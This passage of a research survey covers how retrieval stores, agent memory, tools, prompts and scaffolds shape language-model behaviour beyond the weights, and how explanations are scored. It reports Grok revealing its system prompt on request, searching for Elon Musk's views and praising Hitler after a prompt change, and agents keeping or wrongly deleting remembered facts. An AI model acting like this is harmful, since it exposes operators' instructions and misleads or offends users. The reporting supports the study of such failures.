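Lange and colleagues think the most promising repair is to add up the length of each layer's writing separately, so that writing to four layers incurs a penalty of 4. In the most informative reply, a reader said they had already tried this on Qwen 3 models and seen little difference in how active features were spread across layers. This is one informal test, but it suggests that the shape of the penalty may not be the main cause. Lange and colleagues also propose letting each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. That would reduce the compute needed for training and rule out the longest shortcuts, but a feature could still skip steps within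 those layers.

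## What can a retrieval store or an agent's memory contribute?

Transcoders and attribution graphs describe a network with fixed weights. Many systems also read from a retrieval store, and anyone who edits the store can alter the system's answers without changing the weights. Operators or users usually fill this store, often long after training, whereas an n-gram lookup table is learned along with the rest of the model.

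How much an analysis of the network misses depends on where the stored material enters. In kNN-LM (2019), the store adjusts the output probabilities after the network has finished. In RETRO (2021), extra layers inside the network read retrieved text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system pastes retrieved text into the prompt. *ReFilter* (2026) calls pasting text into the prompt the predominant approach. Agents usually use memory this way too, saving notes or past conversation turns and pasting the relevant ones into later prompts.

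### A store that reverses the network's answer

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built the kNN-LM store by running a trained language model over a text once. At each position they saved the vector that enters the last MLP layer, together with the token that came next. Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, gave them 103 million entries. To predict a token, the system computes the same kind of vector $q$ for the new text and finds the 1,024 nearest saved vectors $k_i$. Each one votes for its saved token $v_i$, and closer ones count for more:

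$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y) \propto \sum_{i:\, v_i = y} e^{-d(k_i,\, q)}$$

where $d$ is the squared distance. The system then mixes this with the network's own prediction:

$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

One test passage describes an early New Zealand rugby tour and breaks off at "Having made a significant impact on the". The next word is "development", which the network gave a probability of 0.124. The store held a similar sentence about the same tour and gave "development" 0.998. With the store weighted at $\lambda = 0.25$, the best value on this data, the mixed probability of "development" is 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124 = 0.34. Suppose the network ranked "game" first, at 0.30. The store gave "game" almost no probability, so its mixed probability would be 0.23 and the system would pick "development". An attribution graph ends at the logits, so it would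 correctly explain why the network ranked "game" first but not why the system picked "development".

If the store puts all its probability on one token, that token becomes the most likely prediction unless the network gives another token a probability higher by at least $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.25$, this threshold is one third. Khandelwal and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.65$ worked best when the store came from a different kind of text than the training data. At that setting the threshold is above 1, so the network's probabilities can never prevent the store's token from ranking first.

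In that experiment, a model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books. Adding a store made from other books lowered it to 20.47 without changing the model's weights. A model trained on books reached 11.89, so the store closed much of the gap between the two models.

### Gains that didn't need retrieval

More surprisingly, kNN-LM also helps when the store contains only the text the network was trained on. On Wikitext-103 it lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Khandelwal and colleagues showed that the network had room to memorize that text by training another copy until its training loss reached zero. Mixing the memorizing copy with the original lowered validation perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store.

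Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, replaced the store with a second output matrix the same size as the network's unembedding. This matrix reads the vector from before the last MLP layer. They trained only the new matrix and mixed its predictions with the original ones. Perplexity fell from 21.75 to 20.35, compared with 19.10 for the full store. By their estimate, the matrix recovered 55% of the store's improvement.

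The search method also affected perplexity. A fast approximate search, which sometimes misses the true nearest entries, gave a better perplexity (19.17) than an exact search (19.74). Xu and colleagues suspect that the approximation prevents overfitting.

The rest of the gain seems to depend on the stored entries. Giving each word several learned vectors didn't close the gap, and perplexity kept improving as the store grew to its full 150 million entries. Since only part of the gain seems to depend on the entries, comparing a system with and without its store can overstate what the contents contribute. The 55% figure applies only to a store built from the training text. An extra output matrix trained on Wikipedia is very unlikely to have supplied what the store of books did.

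### RETRO's gains and copied words

RETRO, introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021), reads its store much earlier. It splits text into chunks of 64 tokens and searches a database for similar chunks. A small encoder processes each match and the text that followed it. The main network reads the encoder's output through extra attention layers, placed at every third layer from the sixth onward. RETRO performed comparably to GPT-3 on the Pile with 25 times fewer parameters. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the gains both to copying and to more general use of the retrieved knowledge.

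Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, found that retrieval helped almost entirely through copying. They trained a retrieval-enhanced transformer with 425 million parameters and measured its loss with and without the retrieval layers. Retrieval lowered the loss by 11% overall, 42% on computer code and 3% on Wikipedia. They then sorted tokens by overlap, which is the length of the longest run of tokens that ends with the token to predict and also appears in the retrieved text. If the text reads "the tower opened in 1889" and a retrieved passage contains "opened in 1889", then "1889" has an overlap of three.

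Nearly all of the improvement from retrieval came from overlapping tokens, and even short overlaps helped. On tokens with no overlap, retrieval helped in some cases and hurt in others, with a slightly harmful net effect. Norlund and colleagues used a small model and a dataset about 2.5% the size of the original, so larger models may make more use of what they retrieve. The model they tested without retrieval layers had also been trained with them, so it may have learned less on its own. However, they point out that the original RETRO performed almost the same as an ordinary model with retrieval turned off.

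Heavy copying is disappointing if you hoped that RETRO would combine retrieved and learned knowledge, but it makes the information easier to locate, because an analyst can search the retrieved passages for copied text such as "1889".

### Retrieved text against learned knowledge

A RAG system sometimes contradicts a correct passage in its own prompt. Sun, Zang and colleagues (*ReDeEP*, 2024) used two scores to look for the reason in Llama-2-7B. The first compares the passage tokens each attention head attends to most with the token the model is writing. The second measures how much each MLP layer changes the prediction, by applying the unembedding to intermediate vectors.

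When an answer was unfaithful to the passage, the first score was lower for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, and the second was higher in late layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads usually find the right text but the model loses the information afterward, while late MLP layers add too much learned knowledge. Correct answers were less likely after adding noise to the heads that copy text, or amplifying the late MLP layers, than after making the same changes to other parts. This shows that these parts matter for correct answers, but it is weaker evidence that they cause wrong ones.

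On the RAGTruth dataset, the combined score detected unfaithful answers with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) showed in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that most of this performance could come from recognizing the task. Annotators had marked 86% of this model's answers as unfaithful when it turned structured data into text, but only 52% in question answering and 46% in summarization. Flagging every data-to-text answer and no others gives an AUC of 0.71. Within the three tasks, ReDeEP scored 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58. On a second dataset, with settings tuned on RAGTruth, it did no better than guessing.

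The scores may not measure reliance on the passage. *LUMINA* (2025) objects that earlier work showed only that such scores correlate with unfaithful answers, and *FACTUM* (2026) calls the unembedding step an unreliable proxy for what the intermediate vectors contain.

Ablations give firmer evidence about how a model reads pasted text. In *HeadMem* (2026), disabling 16 attention heads that look up the question's words in the context lowered a Llama model's score on a long-context test from 82.5 to 54.4. Disabling 16 such heads in Qwen2.5 lowered the score from 71.5 to 44.1. Disabling random sets of heads instead gave a median score of 64.2, and none of the 23 sets tested caused as large a drop. So an analyst can find the reading mechanism in the weights, although the text it reads comes from outside them. These heads miss evidence that shares no token with the question.

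### Deleting an entry to see where a fact is

If deleting an entry stops a system from giving an answer, the answer depended on that entry. If the system can still answer, the fact may also be in the weights or in another entry, or other entries may imply it.

Even kNN-LM can draw support for a prediction from more than one stored entry. For a text ending in "Bizet's", where the next word is "Carmen", the store gives "Carmen" a probability of 0.624 and the network gives it 0.167, for a combined probability of 0.28. The largest single entry contributes 0.356 of the store's 0.624. If we delete that entry and rescale the remaining weights, the store still gives "Carmen" 0.42, and the combined probability is 0.23. If we empty the store, only the network's 0.167 remains.

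Agent memory is harder to clean because a model can infer a fact from ordinary records even when none of them contains it. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark with 456 secrets written into long fictional conversations. A user reveals each secret and later asks the assistant to forget it. The benchmark measures what remains in two ways. Native recovery is how often the assistant answers correctly using its own search. Residual recovery is how often the same model answers correctly when given every surviving record related to the secret.

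The table shows both after the system deletes the direct statement of the secret, and again after a language model picks ten more turns to delete, out of twenty that the system's search proposes. The ranges cover four language models.

| Memory design | Native, statement deleted | Residual, statement deleted | Native, ten more deleted | Residual, ten more deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single turns, word for word | 57–60% | 96–99% | 8–11% | 41–46% |
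| Whole sessions, word for word | 17–29% | 97–99% | 4–11% | 54–64% |
| MemoryBank (turns plus daily summaries) | 40–44% | 93–99% | 13–17% | 72–76% |
| Nemori (rewritten narratives) | 53–65% | 85–94% | 25–33% | 52–57% |
| LightMem (summaries only) | 63–77% | 89–94% | 20–23% | 39–43% |

After the guided deletion, the assistant rarely reveals the secret, but 39–76% of secrets can still be recovered from the store. The weights don't explain this, because a model given only the question and the answer options recovered none of them. Leftover summaries can't be the whole explanation either, since the first two designs don't write any.

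In one case, the user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of its chief financial officer. Four links together imply this: the company hired the firm, a woman owns the firm, she is married to a certain man, and he is the chief financial officer. Two separate turns support each link, and either is enough, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to work out the secret. Deleting one turn leaves 8 ways, and deleting two turns from different links leaves 4. Deleting both turns for the same link leaves none.

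The search had trouble finding those pairs because many of the turns share little wording with the request beyond the names of people and firms. The lowest-ranked turn was 141st by similarity. Only two of the eight turns were among the twenty candidates, and they belonged to different links. When the search returned fifty candidates, the language model found and deleted both turns that established the marriage. Across the benchmark, three well-chosen deletions are enough for the average secret, but residual recovery fell by only about 13 percentage points for each relevant turn the system removed.

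Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to have this kind of redundant trail, so the percentages don't show how often real conversations contain one. Residual recovery also gives the model exactly the right records, which a curious colleague would have to find. It measures what can still be inferred from the store, which a different question or a better search engine could bring out.

### Forget requests that change too little or too much

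An agent's behavior can change through its memory while its weights stay fixed. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, write one turn of a conversation as

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(u_t, W_t, R(M_t, u_t)\big), \qquad M_{t+1} = \mathrm{Write}(M_t, W_t, u_t, a_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the user's message, $a_t$ the reply, $W_t$ the recent conversation and $R$ the search of the memory $M_t$. The weights $\theta$ have no time index because they never change. In the BEMULA benchmark, from October 2026, a short conversation gave a system a new fact of the same type as one it had been asked to forget. In a fresh session, each of the memory systems then stated the new fact at least 71% of the time.

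Removing facts worked much worse. Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems with up to three language models and compared each conversation with a control version in which small talk replaced the requests to forget. No system fully satisfied more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%). This standard is strict, since a system fails if it gets any question about the request wrong, yields to any of several trick prompts or loses an unrelated fact. But even on direct questions, the systems behaved correctly only 7–41% of the time.

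A request to delete a fact often leaves the relevant entries unchanged. A basic RAG memory has no way to delete, so it stores the request as one more turn. SimpleMem compresses each stretch of conversation once and never edits the result. Some systems keep the same fact as a raw turn, an extracted note and a summary, and deleting one copy leaves the others. Replacing an old value with a new one looked more successful, and the two stronger language models gave correct answers at least 62% of the time, but trick prompts usually brought back the old value.

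LangMem, a memory system from LangChain, had the opposite problem with one language model, GPT-5.6-Luna. It deleted facts that no one had asked it to forget, such as the user's street address. Its score for keeping unrelated facts was only 20%, but this overstates the damage. The score counts a fact only if the system also recalled it in the control conversation, where LangMem recalled only about half of the tested facts.

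Both benchmarks test facts about people, not habits or goals. A note such as "skip the tests when in a hurry" would reach the model in the same way, but these results don't show how reliably a model would follow it.

### What the weights alone can establish

For kNN-LM, the weights do set limits on what the whole system can do. The store's probability must lie between 0 and 1, so

$$(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y) \;\le\; p(y) \;\le\; (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y) + \lambda$$

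With $\lambda = 0.25$, if the network gives a token a probability of 0.001, the token's final probability can't exceed 0.251, whatever the store contains. RETRO and RAG have no comparable limit, because retrieved text changes the vectors that later layers work on.

An analyst with only the weights can still learn which heads would copy from a retrieved passage and what the network can answer without one. But a fact the analyst can't find in the weights may be in the store, and the system may not use a fact that is in the weights. *InterpDetect* (2025) cites evidence that models rely too heavily on retrieved text even when their learned knowledge could add to it. Any conclusion about the system's behavior also holds only for a particular state of the store.

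*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Ni and Bi, 2025) describes systems that convert retrieved passages into small weight updates instead of pasting them into the prompt. As with a patched n-gram table, the analyst needs the updates that were active when the model produced the output. Tracing the output to a passage is also harder, because the passage is no longer in the prompt.

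### Saving, exchanging and tracing the store

An auditor needs the weights and a copy of the store to reproduce an answer. The copy should include the search index and its settings, since kNN-LM's perplexity changed when Xu and colleagues switched from approximate to exact search. An agent may also write the auditor's questions into its memory, so each test should start from a fresh copy, as in MemCut.

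The next check is to rerun the system with the store empty. For kNN-LM this means setting $\lambda$ to zero, and for RETRO it means skipping the retrieval layers. Borgeaud and colleagues report that RETRO without retrieval performs nearly as well as an ordinary model. A RAG system with no passages may refuse to answer because it was instructed to rely on them. Swapping the passage for a similar one with a different answer avoids this problem. If the system's answer changes to match, it was using the passage; otherwise it may be relying on its weights or on another entry.

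Tracing an answer to particular entries is simplest in kNN-LM, which gives each entry an explicit weight in the prediction. In RETRO, words that appear in both an entry and the answer are a good guide. When entries are pasted into the prompt as text, the analyst has to remove some and rerun the model. Removing them one at a time can miss all the entries that matter. In the case of the financial officer's wife, the secret can still be recovered without any one of the eight turns, so each turn would look irrelevant, and the analyst has to remove entries in groups.

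A log of retrieved items helps to choose the groups, but it lists only what the search found. Zhang and colleagues suggest also searching by name. In their example, every relevant turn mentions a person or firm that is named in the request or one step away from it, so a search by name could find turns that a search by similar wording had ranked too low.

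## How much of a system's behavior comes from its tools, prompts and surrounding code?

Suppose someone asks an assistant with a code tool to multiply 123,456,789 by 987,654,321. A language model would probably get some digits wrong if it answered directly, but a one-line program returns 121,932,631,112,635,269 every time. The table shows how the task moves through the system.

| Step | What happens | Where it runs |
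|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scaffold joins the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), a description of the tool and the question into one text | Ordinary code |
| 2 | The model scores every possible next token, and a marker that opens a tool call scores highest | Network |
| 3 | The sampler picks the marker | Serving code |
| 4 | The model writes a short program, one token at a time | Network and sampler |
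| 5 | The scaffold recognizes the call and passes the program to the tool | Ordinary code |
| 6 | The tool multiplies the numbers | Outside the model |
| 7 | The scaffold adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again | Ordinary code |
| 8 | The model copies the digits into its answer | Network and sampler |

When a language model uses a code tool to multiply numbers, the network writes the program, calls the tool and copies the result, but the tool does the multiplication. An attribution graph of the last step would show the copying, and it would probably look much the same if the tool had returned a wrong number.

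Systems also use tools for calculations the model could do itself. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested models on easy tasks, such as 235 × 48, that most of the models can solve unaided. Llama-3.3-70B still made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Adding a code tool can therefore move arithmetic from the model's layers to a separate program. An analyst who works out how the layers add two numbers might be explaining a computation the deployed system rarely uses.

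### How a model comes to call a tool

When a tool does the calculation, the model still has to produce the call. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* that one verb in a long prompt can determine whether it does. Qwen3-8B often called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" one. The researchers kept 500 pairs of prompts that showed this contrast.

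Copying the residual stream at the last prompt position in layer 24 from a "write" prompt into its "discuss" partner made the model call the tool on every test prompt. The average difference between the two kinds of prompt is a single vector. Adding it to the "discuss" prompts raised the call rate from 0 to 100%, and subtracting it from the "write" prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0. The same vector had a weaker effect in long customer-service conversations. Adding it turned 70% of text replies into calls, and subtracting it stopped 37% of calls, while a random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5%.

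The scaffold's text also has a large effect on the call rate. Gong and colleagues removed parts of the text and measured the probability that the reply would begin with the tool-call marker.

| Scaffold text in the prompt | Neutral request | Request to analyze |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool description and format template | 85% | 0.4% |
| The same without the format template | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
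| The same without the tool description | 95% | 41% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |

The format template, which shows how to write a tool call, is enough on its own to make a call almost certain, even when the prompt describes no tool. Without the template, the measured call rate is near zero. This difference may overstate the template's effect, because a call attempted in another format would be counted as no call.

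In a transcoder analysis, verbs like "discuss" activated features that make a tool call less likely, while verbs like "write" mostly didn't change the template's effect. Switching off the five strongest of these features, out of 655,360, raised the call rate on "discuss" prompts to 25.5%. The prompt therefore sets the default, and the weights determine when the model departs from it. Six other models showed the same pattern, although the vector had less control over Granite-3.3-8B.

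Models also seem to contain unused information about whether they need a tool. Sun and colleagues had six models attempt each task without tools, then trained a linear classifier to predict failure from the model's internal state before it began to answer. The classifier's AUC was 0.89 to 0.96. It may partly recognize the type of task, since the training and test questions came from the same 15 task environments. But when the researchers used it to choose the opening sentence of each reply, tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. In general, telling the models to use tools sparingly cut necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones.

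A monitor built on these signals would still make many mistakes. In *Beyond the Black Box*, the classifier for GPT-OSS missed 267 of 1,027 steps that needed a tool and wrongly flagged 225 of 966 that didn't.

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model's vectors to predict which tool a request needed, but a separate text encoder that saw only the request did about as well. Their steering experiment is better evidence that the model uses these vectors. Adding the difference between two tools' average vectors switched the call to the target tool in 56–78% of pairs across eight models, while random vectors switched at most 3 of 210. At the last layer, this worked no better than directly raising the score of the tool's name, but it did work better in the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, so the vectors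 there seem to carry part of the choice itself.

### Grok's searches for Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. When asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, the system searched the web and the social network X for Musk's position, then answered "Israel". Another user saw it search for Grok's own earlier statements and answer "Palestine".

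The system prompt didn't explain this. Willison got Grok to reveal its prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The prompt called for sources that represent all sides.

xAI confirmed the behavior a few days later. In the company's account, which Willison (2025) quotes, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but, knowing that xAI had built it, searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Asked for its surname, it had also searched the web and picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI addressed both problems by adding lines to the prompt.

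The weights supplied the association between Grok and Musk, the search tool let the model act on it, and the search results supplied an opinion. Removing the tool would have stopped the searches, but so might different weights or one more sentence in the prompt. xAI's account explains the steps in the model's written reasoning but doesn't establish which internal computation led to them.

The meme dated from July 8, when the Grok bot on X praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, active for 16 hours, and called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", according to iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that an outdated instruction had entered the system prompt and led the bot to mirror the tone of posts on X. This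 is good evidence that a prompt change set off the behavior, but the weights may also have mattered. Another model might have responded differently, which researchers could test by giving it the same instruction.

### Six faults outside Claude's weights

Anthropic has traced two periods of complaints about its Claude models to faults outside the weights. Its *Model output quality* (2025) lists the first as resolved on September 17, 2025, and InfoQ (2025) describes the three causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers the second, which affected its coding agent and two related products in spring 2026.

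| Fault | When | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error related to the context window | Affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at the worst hour, on August 31, 2025 | Request routing |
| Misconfigured servers corrupted output | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Token generation |
| Compiler bug in choosing the top-scoring tokens | Almost two weeks in 2025 | Sampler |
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Product settings |
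| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Agent code |
| New instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to 20, 2026 | System prompt |

The sampler fault shows that a system can go wrong after the network has finished. Many samplers draw only from the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, and a faulty step drops the first. After rescaling, the sampler picks the second token 60% of the time and the third 40%, although every logit was correct. As with kNN-LM's store, an attribution graph would not show the cause.

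The reasoning bug changed the model's behavior by changing its input. Claude Code, the coding agent, normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, including the reasons for each edit. To save money, Anthropic changed the code to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the code kept clearing it on every turn after that, and without those reasons in its input, the model became forgetful and repetitive.

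Anthropic confirmed all three 2026 causes and said that they didn't affect the API, through which other companies use the same models directly. Stella Laurenzo, a user, audited 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited code to editing first (InfoQ, 2026). These symptoms fit Anthropic's account, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed every claim in the audit.

### Why neither part has a fixed share

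A system's performance may not divide into a percentage from the model and a percentage from the scaffold, because the scaffold's contribution can depend on the model. Suppose models A and B attempt the same coding tasks in two scaffolds. The full scaffold runs tests after each edit and returns the error messages, and only model B is good at using them.

| Invented scores | Plain scaffold | Full scaffold |
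|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 50% |
| Model B | 45% | 80% |

Going from model A in the plain scaffold to model B in the full one adds 40 points. If we change the model first, the model adds 5 points and the scaffold 35. If we change the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 10 and the model 30. Both calculations are correct. The difference between them is the interaction, the amount by which the scaffold helps B more than A:

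$$(80 - 45) - (50 - 40) = 25$$

We could average the two orders and attribute 17.5 points to the model and 22.5 to the scaffold, but that split is only a convention. If model B had scored 55% in the full scaffold, the interaction would be zero, and the model would add 5 points and the scaffold 10 in either order.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends this two-by-two design as the minimum for separating the model's effect from that of the scaffold, or "harness". The tasks, scoring, computing environment and stopping rules must be the same in all four cells. Anthropic's test of the instruction to keep replies short came close to this design. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which gave no sign of an interaction between model and instruction.

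### What controlled comparisons found

Zhang and colleagues ran a three-by-three experiment on 100 software-repair tasks, with two runs per cell. The minimal scaffold had no error recovery. The improved scaffold compressed the context and retried failed tool calls. The full scaffold did the same, but also checked the model's work and could return to an earlier state.

| Tasks solved | Minimal | Improved | Full |
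|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold changed the score by at most 5. Each model ranked first with one of the scaffolds. However, the researchers chose models with similar scores and scaffolds that differed a lot, which makes a large scaffold effect more likely. They counted six cases where two models swapped ranks between two scaffolds, but three of these depend on a lead of half a point, or one solved task in 200 attempts.

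The model can matter more when the models being compared differ more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published coding results in which one scaffold scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across scaffolds. These results come from different teams, so they are less controlled than those in the grid.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and 84% when the scaffold gave it separate planning, acting and reviewing roles. These scores exclude attempts that hit a fault in Anthropic's API; counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. For GPT-5.5, the largest gap between scaffolds was 6 points. The Opus result contradicted Starace's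 prediction that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models.

The simple loop also had different tools, which may explain much of its low score. The other two scaffolds had the same tools, and Opus benefited about equally from both. On the easier tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did much worse in one than in the other, so a scaffold's structure can matter even when the tools don't change.

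Other comparisons found little effect on success rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. The scaffold changed a model's score by at most 8 points, mostly within the noise. Token use differed far more. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, one scaffold used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and another used 1.15 million, though the scaffolds may not count tokens in the same way. One scaffold also tended to stop when it was stuck, while another more often submitted a wrong solution, a difference users would notice even if the scores were equal.

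Small tests can make a scaffold effect look more certain than it is. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one setting lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 67% to 40%. The test had only 15 tasks, so this was a drop of 4 tasks, and chance variation in a single run was about 2 tasks.

A model may also work better in a particular scaffold because its developer trained the two together. *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude 4.5 Opus scored 20.5% higher in its developer's scaffold than in a general one. The test covered only ten scenarios and can't separate the effect of training from that of a better scaffold. GLM-4.6, from another company, also scored 10.6% higher in the Claude scaffold.

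*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) estimates how well published rankings would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. On nine benchmarks, rankings of particular model-scaffold pairs scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the models alone, which should hold across scaffolds, scored 0.15 to 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the model-only scores by at most 0.10, because more tasks don't show how a model would perform in an untested scaffold. The estimates are uncertain because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds.

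### Do readable parts need interpretability?

Interpretability researchers have a reasonable case for leaving out tools and prompts. Unlike a weight matrix, a prompt is already in plain language, and engineers can log every tool call and step through the code. Developers have diagnosed problems and changed behavior without sparse autoencoders. Anthropic found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the prompt and rerunning its evaluations. When it later gave Opus 4.7 the relevant code to review, the model found the reasoning bug. xAI changed Grok's searches with a few sentences in its prompt.

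The counterargument is that people can read every part of a system and still miss what the parts do together. The reasoning bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, so finding the cause took more than a week. The instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of testing. Someone could have read Grok's whole prompt and its search instructions without suspecting that the system would look up Musk.

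These failures are a strong argument for testing the whole system, but a weaker one for interpretability, since broader ordinary tests might have caught them. Interpretability is more useful for explaining why a model responds to readable text as it does. The format template in Gong and colleagues' experiment makes a call almost certain, though its wording only describes how to write one. Removing the template revealed this effect, but Gong and colleagues had to analyze the layers to find the features that suppress it when someone asks the model to discuss code.

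How readable the parts are also depends on the reader's access. Anthropic's engineers could inspect the sampler and the routing code, while customers saw only worse answers. Willison could read Grok's prompt because Grok repeated it on request. An outside auditor who has the weights but not the serving code can only infer the effects of the rest of the system by comparing the deployed product with the same model run separately.

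## How can an analyst measure what was left out?

To measure what an explanation leaves out, an analyst can list every component that runs in the model, mark the ones the explanation covers, then remove all the others at once and see how much of the behavior remains. An auditor can make a similar comparison between a deployed product and the same model run on its own. The result is a figure for coverage, the share of a system's computation that an explanation accounts for by a stated measure. This figure depends heavily on which measure the analyst picks and how the components are removed.

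### Listing every operation

An analyst should build the inventory from the program as it runs, because written descriptions simplify. In Wang and colleagues' appendix on GPT-2, the pseudocode has each MLP layer read only the output of the attention layer before it. The real MLP layer reads the whole normalized residual stream, as they explain in the text of the same appendix. An inventory built from the pseudocode would miss a connection in every layer. Tracing software can instead log each operation during a run. For a deployed product, the log must continue past the logits to the sampler and include searches and tool calls.

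The analyst then marks each item as examined, frozen or ignored. The table shows these labels for the main tests behind the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small.

| Operation | Number in the model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Token and position lookups | 2 tables | Ignored; ran normally |
| Attention heads | 144 | 26 examined; the others removed as a group |
| MLP layers | 12 | Ignored; ran normally |
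| LayerNorm steps | 25 | Ignored; ran normally |
| Unembedding | 1 | Used to interpret the heads; ran normally |
| Sampler | 1 | Not run |

An attribution graph of the same prompt would have a different list, with the attention patterns and normalization denominators frozen.

If an ignored part runs normally instead of being removed, it still contributes to the result, and its contribution counts toward the explanation's score. For example, when Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every MLP layer after the first with its average, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell from 3.56 to −1.1. A report should therefore state that any score for the 26 heads also depends on 12 working MLP layers.

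### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues defined three measures for a circuit $C$ in a model $M$. Let $F(C)$ be the right name's average lead when only the circuit's heads are active and every other head's output is replaced by an average. The first measure is faithfulness, the difference between the circuit and the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For the 26 heads it is 0.46. That is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance.

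A circuit can be faithful and still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms for a task, and either one is enough. A circuit with only the first will match the model perfectly. To expose the omission, the analyst removes the first mechanism from both. The circuit now fails, but the model still works. Completeness generalizes this test by requiring that, for every set of parts $K$ inside the circuit, the difference

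$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small, where $C \setminus K$ means the circuit without $K$.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such sets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and the differences were small. They then built sets one head at a time, choosing each head to increase the difference. This search found a difference of 3.09, or 87% of the original lead, so small differences on random sets don't show that a circuit is complete.

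Faithfulness alone is a weak test of whether a circuit leaves anything out. A smaller circuit that omitted both the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's score differed from the model by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But it was clearly less complete than the full circuit when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

The entire model is perfectly faithful and complete, so a third measure has to penalize padding. Minimality requires that, for each head $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a large difference:

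$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head in the circuit passed with at least 1% of the original lead. That threshold is low, but it rules out heads that do nothing.

### Testing the description as well as the parts

These measures show whether the analyst has found the right parts, but not whether the analyst understands them. Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, tests both. It treats an explanation as a claim about which activations an analyst can swap without changing the behavior.

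Suppose the explanation is that a certain head reports only whether the current name has appeared before. The analyst runs the model on one sentence but takes that head's output from a different sentence, chosen at random from those that also repeat a name. Any part that the explanation calls irrelevant gets its output from a completely random sentence. If the explanation is right, the model should predict as well as before. A common score is the share of the loss recovered:

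$$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. With losses of 5.0 for the shuffled outputs, 3.2 for the scrubbed model and 3.0 for the original, the score is 1.8/2.0, or 90%.

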